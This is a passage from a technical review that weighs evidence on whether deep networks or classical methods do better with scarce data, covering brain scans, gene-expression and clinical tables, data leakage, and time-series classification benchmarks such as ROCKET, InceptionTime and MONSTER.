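A few months later, Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, objected that Schulz and colleagues had mostly deprived the deep networks of their main advantage, the ability to learn their own features from an image. A network has much less to learn from if it receives only 164 measurements taken from the scan, or a single slice.

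Abrol and colleagues used scans of 12,314 people, also from UK Biobank. They gave two convolutional networks three-dimensional maps of each person's grey matter, with about 2.1 million points per map. The classical methods received the same maps compressed to 784 numbers in three different ways. The team repeated every comparison on random splits of the data, 20 times for most tasks.

| Task | Training scans | Network | Best classical method |
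|---|---|---|---|
| Ten age and sex groups, accuracy | 10,000 | 58.2% | 51.2% (SVM) |
| Sex, accuracy | 10,000 | 98.3% | 97.5% (linear discriminant analysis) |
| Age, average error | 10,000 | 2.94 years | 3.25 years (kernel ridge regression) |
| Score on a test of mental function, average error | 428 | 1.74 points | 1.81 points |

The last row comes from a different collection of scans, which included people with Alzheimer's disease. Its difference is statistically significant but very small.

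In their own study, Schulz and colleagues had added a late test on whole scans, which seemed to contradict this. A three-dimensional network and a linear model had each explained 61% of the variation in age. Abrol and colleagues traced the tie to a programming error. The usual formula for the share of variation explained is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a person's true age, ŷᵢ the predicted age and ȳ the average true age. The code for the network had swapped the true and predicted ages, so the denominator measured the spread of the predictions. Predictions usually vary less than true ages, because an uncertain model guesses close to the average. The smaller denominator made the network's score too low. If the spread of its predictions matched their accuracy, as in a well-calibrated model, a swapped score of 0.61 would correspond to a correct one of about 0.72. The error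 did not affect the accuracy scores, or the results on regional measurements and slices.

The two teams used similar numbers of scans from the same source, so sample size can't explain their disagreement, but the inputs can explain much of it. Abrol and colleagues tested this by giving the classical methods the numbers from a late layer of their trained network. With these features, the classical methods separated the ten groups as well as the network did.

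But that also makes the seven-point lead partly a result of how the team compressed the scans. Schulz and colleagues chose the figure of 784 to match the number of pixels in a digit image, not for a medical reason. The best of the three compressions took random mixtures of all the points in the map. In a later test by the same team, a linear model with 1,024 carefully chosen mixtures identified people's sex with 98.0% accuracy after training on 8,000 scans. That is slightly above the best classical score in the table, which came from training on 10,000 scans, although the test groups differed. The networks were also given processed scans, in which software had already isolated the grey matter, fitted it to a template and smoothed it.

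With 100 scans, Abrol and colleagues found no substantial difference between the neural networks and the classical methods. With 2,000 or more, the networks did significantly better than all six classical methods. Adding scans therefore helped the networks more, as the data-scarcity argument predicts. The argument also predicts that networks do worse than classical methods on small samples, which the experiment did not find.

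### A small network with fifty scans

*Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks* reports an even better result for networks on small samples. Its network has 3 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as a three-dimensional ResNet-18. The researchers trained it to predict age on samples of 50 to 12,949 people from UK Biobank and compared it with elastic net, a linear regression that combines the L1 and L2 penalties. The network had the lower error at every sample size, even with 50 people. The researchers left an SVM out of the main comparison because it had done no better than elastic net in their tests.

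Careful training mattered more when there were fewer scans. With 12,949 people, dropout and slightly shifted or mirrored copies of the scans reduced the average error by 0.46 years, to 2.14. With 2,072 people, they reduced it by 0.85 years, to 2.82. Adding one fully connected layer near the end of the network then raised the error to 3.59 years. On the full dataset, the choice of training algorithm alone changed the error by about a quarter of a year. These results support the view that poor training explains much of the gap, and it may also explain why other groups found no advantage for networks on scans.

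Averaging the predictions of several networks also reduced the error, as the variance explanation predicts. Using scans of 2,590 people, the researchers trained 20 networks from different random starts, five on each of four versions of the scans. The average of their predictions was off by 2.58 years, compared with about 2.8 for a single network. The gain was largest for pairs of networks whose errors were least alike. Doubling the number of people reduced the error by 0.3 to 0.4 years, so averaging gave more than half the improvement of doubling the data.

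The results for 50 or 100 scans need careful interpretation, though. Abrol and colleagues kept 1,157 other people for validation at every training size, so they had even more help in deciding when to stop training a network on 100 scans than Xu and colleagues had with their CNNs. They used the same people to choose settings for the classical methods, so the validation group gave neither side an unfair advantage, but a hospital with only 100 patients would have no such group. The lightweight network also ran with settings that its designers had found to work on much larger samples.

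Age and sex are also unusually reliable labels, whereas a diagnosis of depression may depend on the doctor. A network that beats a linear model at predicting age from 50 scans might therefore have no advantage in predicting depression from the same number.

### Gene expression and other very wide tables

For gene expression and other molecular data, the largest recent comparison comes from Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*. They collected 94 public datasets from eight fields, including gene activity, proteins, drug discovery and patient records. Of these, 36 have more than 2,000 columns, and the widest has 39,969. They ran 21 methods on all the datasets and tuned nearly all of them, trying up to 100 settings each within a time limit. These are some of the average ranks, where 1 is best and 21 worst:

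| Method | Type | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | pretrained network | 8.0 |
| TabM | network trained from scratch | 8.2 |
| RealMLP | network trained from scratch | 8.5 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 9.1 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 10.5 |
| Plain MLP | network trained from scratch | 10.6 |
| SVM | classical | 10.8 |
| Elastic net | penalised linear model | 10.9 |
| Ridge regression | penalised linear model | 11.2 |
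| Random forest | classical | 11.6 |
| Linear model without tuning | linear model | 15.2 |

Even a plain MLP ranked about level with the SVM and slightly ahead of the random forest, so the classical classifiers had no general advantage on these data. TabM, which efficiently trains many MLPs at once and averages them, did much better. However, the differences were small, and none between any two of the ten best methods, from TabICLv2 down to LightGBM, was statistically significant.

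Classical methods can also run short of data. The forest ranked below elastic net and ridge regression, although both are limited to straight boundaries. The linear model without tuning ranked about four places below the penalised ones, so penalties seem to matter a great deal on such wide tables.

Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues also looked for dataset properties that correlated with performance, scoring each family of methods by its best member on each dataset. Networks trained from scratch did relatively better on datasets with more rows (correlation 0.37). Linear models, SVMs and nearest-neighbour methods, grouped as one family, did relatively better on datasets with more columns per patient (correlation 0.44). Both results remained significant after correction for 180 tests, whereas no result did in Herre and colleagues' similar analysis of 51 general tables.

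This is some of the better support for the data-scarcity argument in medicine, but it is a correlation across datasets. The wide tables with few patients come mostly from molecular biology, while the long ones may come from hospital records or drug screening. Networks also did relatively worse on tables with strongly correlated columns, which are common in gene data because genes that work together often have correlated values. The kind of data could therefore explain part of the apparent effect of size.

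The wide tables also complicate the argument about rotation. Principal component analysis replaces the original columns with mixtures of them and keeps the mixtures that vary most. On the 36 datasets with more than 2,000 columns, this step improved TabICLv2's results on 26 and let it finish on another where it had failed. If individual columns carried the important information, the step should have made results worse, as random rotation did for the trees in Grinsztajn and colleagues' experiment. But when hundreds of genes rise and fall together, a mixture of them can be a more reliable measurement than any single gene. The same step improved the results of two versions of TabPFN, which can already create similar mixtures internally, on fewer than a third of the datasets.

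### Pretraining for tables with thousands of genes

Pretrained networks have difficulty with gene-expression data because the artificial tables they are trained on usually have far fewer columns. In *TabPFN-Wide* (2025), the developers continued TabPFN's pretraining on artificial tables with very many columns and few rows. The resulting model can handle more than 50,000 columns, and they report that it performs as well as the original on ordinary tables.

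López-García and Bote-Curiel (2026), in *TabOmics*, built a small network for the same purpose, with 7.3 million parameters, and pretrained it only on artificial tables. On 46 classification tasks with many columns and few patients, it had an average AUC of 0.943, the highest of the models they evaluated. It beat TabPFN-3.5, which is about 30 times larger, on 32 of the 46 tasks. As with ordinary tables, the kind of pretraining seems to matter more than network size.

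TabBench-Bio, a public benchmark released in 2026, rates such models against a random forest on 46 biomedical datasets. Its standard test gives each method 100 training rows and up to 10,000 columns. As on TabArena, a random forest with default settings is set at 1,000 points. According to *Seldon TFM family*, whose developer has its own models on the leaderboard, Kumo-Tabular led in mid-November 2026 with a rating of 1,240. Seldon had 1,210 and TabPFN-3.5 had 1,193.

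A lead of 210 points means Seldon should beat the default forest in about 77% of comparisons. On TabArena's more ordinary tables, Seldon leads by 904 points, which means it should win more than 99%. If prior knowledge helps most when data are scarce, one might expect a larger lead at 100 rows than on TabArena, where tables have at least 500.

One possible reason is that the artificial tables resemble gene-expression data less closely than they resemble ordinary tables. Another is that the results are noisier. A model trained on 100 patients depends heavily on which patients are in the sample, so the better method loses more often by chance, and that alone narrows the gap between the ratings. TabBench-Bio also scores predicted labels, and a single patient affects that score more than it affects the AUC, which TabArena uses for two-class tasks. The forest may be further behind than its rating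 suggests, or it may be harder to beat on such data.

### Established methods on patient records

Patient records usually have many more rows and fewer columns than gene-expression data. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve older methods, including random forests, SVMs, MLPs and several kinds of boosted trees. The twelve tasks included predicting inherited hearing loss, the spread of liver cancer and survival after bowel cancer. The datasets had 788 to 139,528 patients and 15 to 1,877 columns. The rarest outcome affected 2.5% of patients.

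TabPFN had a higher AUC than the best older method on two tasks and a lower one on the other ten. Most differences were within 0.02, and TabPFN typically took more than five times as long to run. The best older method was a form of boosted trees on eleven tasks and a random forest on one. The "established machine learning" in the title is therefore mostly gradient boosting, and the result shows little about SVMs or networks trained from scratch.

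For each task, the researchers compared TabPFN with whichever of the twelve rivals had scored highest on the test data, which makes its ten losses in twelve tasks less damaging than they sound. If all thirteen methods were equally good and only luck separated them, TabPFN would come first on about one of the twelve tasks, slightly fewer than the two it won.

Shaktah and colleagues report that the confidence intervals never overlapped, but those intervals don't show how much the scores would change with other test patients. The team resampled the training patients 100 times and always tested on the same 30% of patients, so the intervals reflect only variation in the training sample. The smallest dataset leaves about 236 patients for testing. If half of them had the outcome and the true AUC were 0.8, the standard error of the AUC would be about 0.03, larger than most of the differences between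 methods. Two methods tested on the same patients tend to make the same mistakes, so the error in the difference between them is smaller than that, but still too large to ignore.

Replacing missing numbers with −9 may also have favoured trees. If a patient's cholesterol is missing, a tree can separate the −9 from real values with a single cut. An SVM measures distances, so the −9 would count as an impossibly low cholesterol and place the patient far from everyone else. TabPFN was pretrained on tables with missing values, but here it received the −9s instead.

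In earlier clinical studies, TabPFN did not consistently do better or worse than older methods. Shaktah and colleagues list 21 comparisons on medical data. By their count, TabPFN did better in seven, the older methods did better in seven, and the results were mixed in the rest. *TabBioMed* found no significant difference between TabPFN-2.5 and CatBoost.

Near-ties like these may mean that the records contain limited information about the outcome. In the task on amyloidosis, a heart disease, TabPFN and the boosted trees typically agreed on 7 to 10 of the 20 most important columns, out of as many as 1,877, so they seem to have relied on much of the same evidence. If age and tumour stage account for most of what can be known about a patient's survival, any decent method will use them, and a better one can improve the predictions only slightly. A learning curve on which every method flattened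 at the same level would be stronger evidence for this explanation, but Shaktah and colleagues didn't vary the number of patients.

### Leakage between training and test patients

In medical datasets, information about the test patients can get into the training data in many ways, a problem called leakage. If a hospital has ten scans of each of 50 patients and splits the 500 scans at random into training and test sets, nearly every test scan will have several others from the same patient in the training set. A model can then score well by matching the patient's skull to the diagnosis in the training data, without learning anything about the disease.

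This kind of leakage favours methods that can memorise individual cases. A network, a deep forest or an SVM with a narrow kernel can do this, but a heavily penalised linear model mostly can't. The leakage could therefore make a network look better than a linear model even if it would do no better on new patients. It could also hide a real difference between a network and a forest if both get nearly every test scan right. Keeping all of a patient's records on the same side of the split prevents this, and Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues did so where their datasets identified these groups of records.

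Choosing columns before setting aside the test data causes a different leak. Among 10,000 genes that have nothing to do with a disease, about 500 will differ by chance between sick and healthy patients at the usual 5% level. If a researcher picks those 500 using all the patients and only then sets some aside for testing, the chosen genes will also appear to work on the test patients. An SVM trained on them could score well, while a network trained on all 10,000 genes would do no better than guessing, which is the correct result. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues avoided this by repeating the data preparation within each training set.

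The scanner or hospital can also reveal the label. If most of the sick patients come from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, a model can learn to predict the label by telling the scanners apart. A network that takes the whole image as input has more chances to do this than a linear model that receives 164 measurements of brain regions. The UK Biobank scans that Schulz and colleagues used all came from one site, which rules out this explanation for their results. For the same reason, their study can't show how well any of the methods would work on scans from a new hospital.

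Schulz and colleagues note that, for most brain disorders, earlier studies with more patients reported lower accuracy. Vabalas and colleagues found a similar pattern for autism. Leakage and small test groups may help explain it.

Unequal effort can distort a comparison even without leakage. With the same number of scans, classical methods did considerably better in Abrol and colleagues' study than in Schulz and colleagues'. This may be because Schulz and colleagues stopped fitting after 100 or 1,000 steps, while Abrol and colleagues allowed 10,000. If so, some of the earlier linear models and SVMs had not finished training, and a network could have beaten them for that reason alone.

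## Tests on time series

A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as 500 readings from a trace of one heartbeat. In time-series classification, each whole series has one label. A program might learn from 200 labelled heartbeats to tell normal beats from abnormal ones. Forecasting is a different task, predicting a series' next readings. The number of examples in a classification task is the number of series, regardless of their length. Recording each of the 200 heartbeats with 5,000 readings instead of 500 gives ten times as many numbers but still only 200 labels.

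Time series are a useful test of the data-scarcity argument because a rival explanation, that the network's assumptions don't suit the data, is weaker here. Convolutional networks (CNNs) make assumptions that suit heartbeat recordings well, whereas those of an MLP suit tables badly. If trained CNNs still do worse than classical classifiers on small sets of heartbeats, the more likely cause is that they can't learn good filters from so few examples.

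Most of the evidence comes from the University of California, Riverside (UCR) archive, a public collection that grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 128 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018, *The UCR Time Series Archive*). The data include heart traces, hand movements, leaf outlines and the light spectra of meat. In an earlier version with 85 datasets, the training sets ranged from 16 to 8,926 series, and twenty had 50 or fewer. Across the 142 datasets that researchers now commonly use, the median training set has 217 series (Dempster, Foumani and colleagues, 2025, *MONSTER*).

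Many of the test sets are also small, which makes individual results sensitive to small changes. Another researcher told Dau and colleagues that their published results for a simple, deterministic method differed from the researcher's own by as much as 6% on some datasets. The results differed because one copy of the data had six decimal places and the other had eight.

### From nearest neighbours to trained networks

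The traditional baseline is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new series the label of the most similar training series. Here are three invented heartbeats with six readings each:

| Heartbeat | Readings | Label |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0 | ? |
| Training 1 | 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0 | normal |
| Training 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | abnormal |

The new beat has the same shape as the normal one but comes one reading later. Adding up the squared differences at each reading gives a distance of 10 to the normal beat and 4 to the abnormal one, so the new beat is wrongly labelled abnormal. Dynamic time warping corrects this by letting each reading match a slightly earlier or later one, as long as the matches never go backwards in time. The distance to the normal beat then falls to 0, while the distance to the abnormal beat stays at 4 because that beat has nothing to match the new beat's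 peak of 3.

The user has one main setting to choose, the number of readings by which matches may shift. Users typically leave out each training series in turn and pick the limit that labels the most of them correctly. Dau and colleagues found that this goes wrong only on very small training sets, so even a method with a single setting can have too few examples to tune on.

A second approach calculates summary features of each series and gives them to an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest or an SVM. One popular set, Catch22, has 22 features. Another method, Quant, repeatedly cuts the series in half, records how the values in each piece are distributed, and trains a large collection of randomised decision trees on the results. This collection is similar to a random forest, but its trees choose their split points more randomly.

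The leading trained networks are CNNs. The time-series version of ResNet has nine convolutional layers. *InceptionTime* (2019) introduced a network that applies filters of 10, 20 and 40 readings side by side, so it can pick up both short and long patterns. The InceptionTime classifier averages five such networks, trained from different random starts, because a single network's accuracy varied a lot from one start to the next and the archive's small training sets made variance a particular concern.

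### Ten thousand filters that nobody trains

Dempster, Petitjean and Webb (2019), in *ROCKET*, proposed a method that uses convolution but skips the step of learning the filters.

1. The program generates 10,000 filters with random weights, each 7, 9 or 11 weights long, and gives each a random constant. It stretches many of them by leaving gaps between the weights, so that one filter may cover a few neighbouring readings and another the whole series.
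2. It slides every filter along the series and calculates the weighted sum at each position.
3. For each filter it keeps two numbers, the largest sum and the share of positions where the sum is positive. Every series thus becomes a list of 20,000 features.
4. It trains a linear classifier on these features, with an L2 penalty whose strength it chooses by cross-validation.

A filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 and a constant of zero gives sums of −1, −1, 4 and −1 on the new heartbeat, so the largest sum is 4 and the positive share is 0.25. The normal training beat gives −1, 4, −1 and −1, so its two features are the same even though its spike comes earlier. The abnormal beat gives −1, 1, 0 and 1, so its largest sum is 1 and its positive share is 0.5. A random filter will rarely detect spikes this cleanly, but some of the 10,000 will be roughly right, and a linear classifier can add up weak evidence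 from many of them.

Only the fourth step uses the labels. If the linear classifier is logistic regression, ROCKET amounts to a CNN with one convolutional layer whose filters keep their random starting values. On the 85 older datasets, ROCKET ranked slightly ahead of InceptionTime and of HIVE-COTE, a large committee of different classifiers that had been the most accurate method, though the differences were not statistically significant. It did this despite having about 92 features per training series on a UCR dataset of median size, where one would expect severe overfitting judging by the number of parameters alone. Dempster, Petitjean and Webb had used 40 of the 85 datasets while designing ROCKET. On the other 45, a tree-based method called TS-CHIEF ranked first, again without a significant lead.

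Accuracy varies little with the random choice of filters. When the researchers drew new sets of filters, accuracy on a typical dataset had a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. A separate study of the same archive found an average standard deviation of 1.5 points for ResNet across different random starts. The method also doesn't need random filters to be accurate. According to *HYDRA* (2022), a later version called MiniROCKET uses a fixed set and is essentially as accurate.

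Dempster, Petitjean and Webb suggested that good filters may be hard to learn from small datasets, which would give random ones an advantage. ROCKET's success shows that convolution suits time series so well that even untrained filters are enough. Only the results of trained CNNs on the same data can show whether training the filters fails.

### Trained networks do well on small archives

At first, researchers expected trained networks to perform poorly. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the time-series ResNet, says that the network "obviously" overfits more easily because the UCR datasets are small and lack variety.

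*Deep learning for time series classification* (2018), a review by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, was the first large test. They trained nine kinds of network on the 85 datasets, each from ten random starts. ResNet was the most accurate on 50 of the datasets. When they compared their results with published results for other methods, they found no significant difference between ResNet and HIVE-COTE, even though ResNet had the same settings on every dataset. They were surprised that such a deep network reached high accuracy with training sets of 50 series or fewer.

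The most thorough comparison is by Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023), in *Bake off redux*, an update of a 2017 contest between time-series classifiers. They ran the methods themselves on 112 UCR datasets, dividing each into training and test series in 30 different ways. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Method | Type | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2.0 | committee of several kinds of classifier | 89.1 |
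| MultiROCKET-Hydra | untrained filters, linear classifier | 88.4 |
| H-InceptionTime | five trained CNNs, averaged | 87.6 |
| InceptionTime | five trained CNNs, averaged | 87.4 |
| MiniROCKET | untrained filters, linear classifier | 87.4 |
| Hydra | untrained filters, linear classifier | 87.0 |
| ROCKET | untrained filters, linear classifier | 86.8 |
| Quant | randomised trees on summary features | 86.7 |
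| ResNet | one trained CNN | 83.3 |
| Nearest neighbour with time warping | distance between series | 75.6 |
| Basic CNN | one trained CNN | 72.7 |

H-InceptionTime adds hand-set filters to InceptionTime to detect rises, falls and peaks. Without these filters, the trained networks were still slightly ahead of ROCKET and Quant, and almost 12 points ahead of nearest neighbour. On an archive where half of the training sets have only a couple of hundred series, well-designed deep networks therefore match most of their rivals but trail the best ones. HIVE-COTE 2.0 beat H-InceptionTime on 73 datasets and lost on 35, a significant difference. MultiROCKET-Hydra beat it on 66 and lost on 42, which falls just short of significance (p = 0.06).

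The four-point gap between ResNet and InceptionTime is larger than the gap between InceptionTime and HIVE-COTE 2.0. Some of the improvement comes from averaging networks, as the variance explanation predicts. *InceptionTime* reports no significant further benefit beyond five networks. But InceptionTime also beat an average of five ResNets on 54 of 85 datasets and lost on 23, so the network's design matters too. A researcher who had tried only ResNet or the basic CNN might have concluded that the datasets were too small for deep learning.

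The main comparison includes no ordinary random forest and no SVM on summary features, so it shows little about those classical classifiers. The closest method to a forest in it is Quant. Researchers had also spent years designing methods with the UCR datasets in view, so Middlehurst and colleagues collected 30 more datasets, with 17 to 2,403 training series each. On these, H-InceptionTime fell outside the leading group, which included Quant, MultiROCKET-Hydra and HIVE-COTE 2.0. The networks' near-parity on the older datasets may depend partly on researchers' familiarity with them.

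### Rankings by number of training series

Middlehurst and colleagues also ranked eight leading methods on all 142 datasets, grouped by the size of the training set. Lower ranks are better.

| Training series | Datasets | HIVE-COTE 2.0 | MultiROCKET-Hydra | Quant | H-InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 42 | 2.70 | 3.68 | 4.58 | 5.20 |
| 100 to 299 | 32 | 2.81 | 3.39 | 4.80 | 4.20 |
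| 300 to 699 | 47 | 3.26 | 3.17 | 4.50 | 4.32 |
| 700 or more | 21 | 3.71 | 2.67 | 4.14 | 3.86 |

With fewer than 100 training series, H-InceptionTime came sixth of the eight. With 300 or more it came third, and its gap to HIVE-COTE 2.0 shrank from 2.5 places to almost nothing. The data-scarcity argument predicts this improvement. Most of it had already happened in the group with 100 to 299 series, so the turning point is low.

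The comparison with MultiROCKET-Hydra fits the data-scarcity argument less well. If the networks' problem is learning filters from few examples, they should steadily catch up with a method that learns no filters as training sets grow. H-InceptionTime was 1.5 places behind MultiROCKET-Hydra on the smallest training sets, 0.8 behind on the next group, and 1.2 behind on both of the larger groups. Extra series seem to have helped the linear classifier applied to the untrained filters' output about as much as they helped the networks. As with tables, though, the groups contain different datasets, so they may differ in more than size.

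H-InceptionTime's average rank shows no similar trend with series length. It was 4.86 on series with fewer than 200 readings, 3.19 on those with 500 to 999, and 4.80 on those with 1,000 or more. On heart traces, H-InceptionTime came fifth of eight, and HIVE-COTE 2.0 came first.

The most striking failure of a deep network in the archive was on DiatomSizeReduction, a dataset with only 16 training series. ResNet labelled 30% of the test series correctly, whereas Time-CNN, a tiny network with 18 filters, labelled 95% correctly. This was an exception, as ResNet usually did better than Time-CNN on small training sets. On the datasets with fewer than 100 training series, ResNet had an average rank of 1.67 among the nine networks, compared with 4.37 for Time-CNN. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' own rankings therefore don't support their general claim that Time-CNN succeeds on small datasets because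 it has so few filters.

### Making small training sets larger

If neural networks underperform because they have too few training series, adding synthetic ones might help. *Data augmentation using synthetic data for time series classification* (2018) tested this by training ResNet on UCR datasets with synthetic series added. Accuracy rose sharply on DiatomSizeReduction. Plain nearest neighbour already reaches 97% on that dataset, so the task is easy, and ResNet had apparently missed the pattern because it had too few examples. Across the whole archive, however, the improvement was not significant (p > 0.41), and accuracy fell slightly on some datasets.

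This is weak evidence against the data-scarcity argument, because series generated from the training set add variety but no new information. Real heartbeats from new patients might have helped where synthetic ones didn't. Cutting the existing series into slices is no substitute for new data. Two of the nine networks in the 2018 review trained on short slices, each labelled the same as the full series, and they ranked last. A slice of an abnormal heartbeat may leave out the only abnormal part, so the network learns to label normal readings as abnormal.

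Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained ResNet on increasing numbers of the original training series from one artificial dataset, TwoPatterns. Its accuracy rose as they added series and reached 100% with three quarters of them. This shows that ResNet benefits from more data, but not whether it benefits more than other methods do, because the test included no other method trained on the same samples.

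### MONSTER, a collection of large datasets

Dempster, Foumani and colleagues argue that the UCR archive has skewed the field. Variance matters most in small samples, so low-variance methods do best on a benchmark of small datasets, and researchers then keep refining those methods. On this view, deep networks have had less influence on time-series classification than on image recognition because few of the benchmarks had enough data for them. Dau and colleagues had answered complaints about dataset size by suggesting that someone might build a separate archive of massive datasets. MONSTER is such an archive, with 29 datasets that each contain between 10,299 and 59 million series. The data include whale calls, brain signals, satellite measurements of crops and readings from phones in people's pockets.

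To illustrate the argument, the team trained two small CNNs on increasingly large samples of one satellite dataset. The first had a single layer of 100 fixed random filters, and the second had two layers of 100 learned filters. The first made fewer errors than the second on small samples but more on large ones. This is the most direct evidence that learning filters takes more data than using random ones, but it comes from one dataset, and the second network was also deeper. Neither network had explicit regularisation, which, according to the third view, is what a trained network needs most when data are scarce.

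The main results cover all 29 datasets. The last column gives the number of datasets on which each method made fewer errors than Hydra, the method with untrained filters that was closest to ROCKET.

| Method | Type | Average error (%) | Datasets won against Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quant | randomised trees on summary features | 18.8 | 21 |
| ConvTran | trained CNN combined with a transformer | 19.5 | 23 |
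| H-InceptionTime | five trained CNNs, averaged | 19.7 | 24 |
| Hydra | untrained filters, linear classifier | 22.7 | – |
| TempCNN | trained CNN | 25.3 | 17 |
| Extremely randomised trees | trees on the raw readings | 27.4 | 14 |
| FCN | trained CNN | 28.8 | 13 |

The best networks' lead over untrained filters grew with larger datasets, but their lead over trees did not. H-InceptionTime was more accurate than Hydra, which uses untrained filters, by 0.6 points on the small datasets of the UCR archive and by 3 points on the large datasets of MONSTER. Against Quant, which uses trees on simple summaries of the series, it was 0.9 points more accurate on the small datasets and 0.9 points less accurate on the large ones. Neither difference from Quant is significant, and H-InceptionTime had fewer errors than Quant on 17 of the 29 large datasets. Quant's better average there is partly due to a few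 satellite datasets on which every method without trees did badly. Still, even with tens of thousands of series or more, the networks did not have the clear lead over trees that the data-scarcity argument would lead us to expect.

The networks may not have finished learning on the largest datasets, because the team limited each training run to about 24 hours, or to a single pass through the data if that took longer. The team also did not include HIVE-COTE 2.0, the leader on the UCR archive. *The Meta-Learning Gap* (2025) explains that it takes far too long to train on datasets of this size.

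Not all of MONSTER's series are independent. One of its activity datasets has 56,228 series from only 14 people, and each test uses people who were not in the training data. The dataset is therefore still small for predicting a new person's movements.

### Classifiers pretrained on artificial series

The fourth view predicts that pretraining should help on the UCR archive, and studies from 2026 support this. Feofanov, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Turning TS2Vec into a Foundation Model for Time Series Classification*, worked with TS2Vec, a CNN that turns a series into a list of features. In its original form, TS2Vec learns its filters separately on each dataset, without using the labels. Feofanov and colleagues instead trained a modified version once, on artificial series, and then froze it. A random forest or logistic regression learned the labels from the resulting features. The table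 shows average accuracy on 128 UCR datasets:

| Source of the features | With a random forest (%) | With logistic regression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch22+, summaries designed by hand | 79.7 | 77.0 |
| TS2Vec, trained on each dataset | 79.8 | 81.4 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained for forecasting | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| TS2Vec-FM, pretrained on artificial series | 81.8 | 83.3 |
| MantisV2, pretrained for classification | 82.0 | 83.6 |

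Filters learned from artificial series were about 2 points better than filters learned from the dataset at hand. This suggests that small datasets make good filters hard to learn, as Dempster, Petitjean and Webb suspected. But the pretrained version also produces twice as many features and receives each series in two forms, one with its original scale and one without, which may explain part of the gain. Feofanov and colleagues also used accuracy on the UCR archive to decide which saved version of the network to keep, which may slightly inflate its accuracy there. The forest's accuracy rose even more, from 69.5% to 73.6%, on a second archive that they didn't use for that choice, which contains series with several measurements at each moment.

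The amount of pretraining data made little difference. Using 2 million artificial series instead of 100,000 raised the forest's accuracy on the UCR archive by 0.7 points. The pretraining task may matter more. Chronos-2, which was pretrained to forecast, has about 27 times as many parameters as TS2Vec-FM, but its features are less useful for classification.

In *TimEE*, Küken, Hoo and colleagues (2026) applied the method behind TabPFN to time series. They pretrained their network on 7 million artificial tasks and no real series. In each task, a program generates signals that influence one another over time, and the classes differ either in which signals are linked or in how fast an outside signal drives them. The second kind of difference is like that between a fast and a slow heartbeat. On the 128 UCR datasets, TimEE had the best average rank by AUC and the third best by accuracy.

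Both sets of results are averages over the whole archive, so they don't show whether pretraining helps most on the smallest training sets, as it seems to on tabular data. Feofanov and colleagues' main comparison also leaves out ROCKET and InceptionTime. The accuracies it reports are lower than those in Middlehurst and colleagues' table, but the two studies used different collections of datasets, so we can't tell from these figures whether pretrained filters are better than 10,000 random ones.
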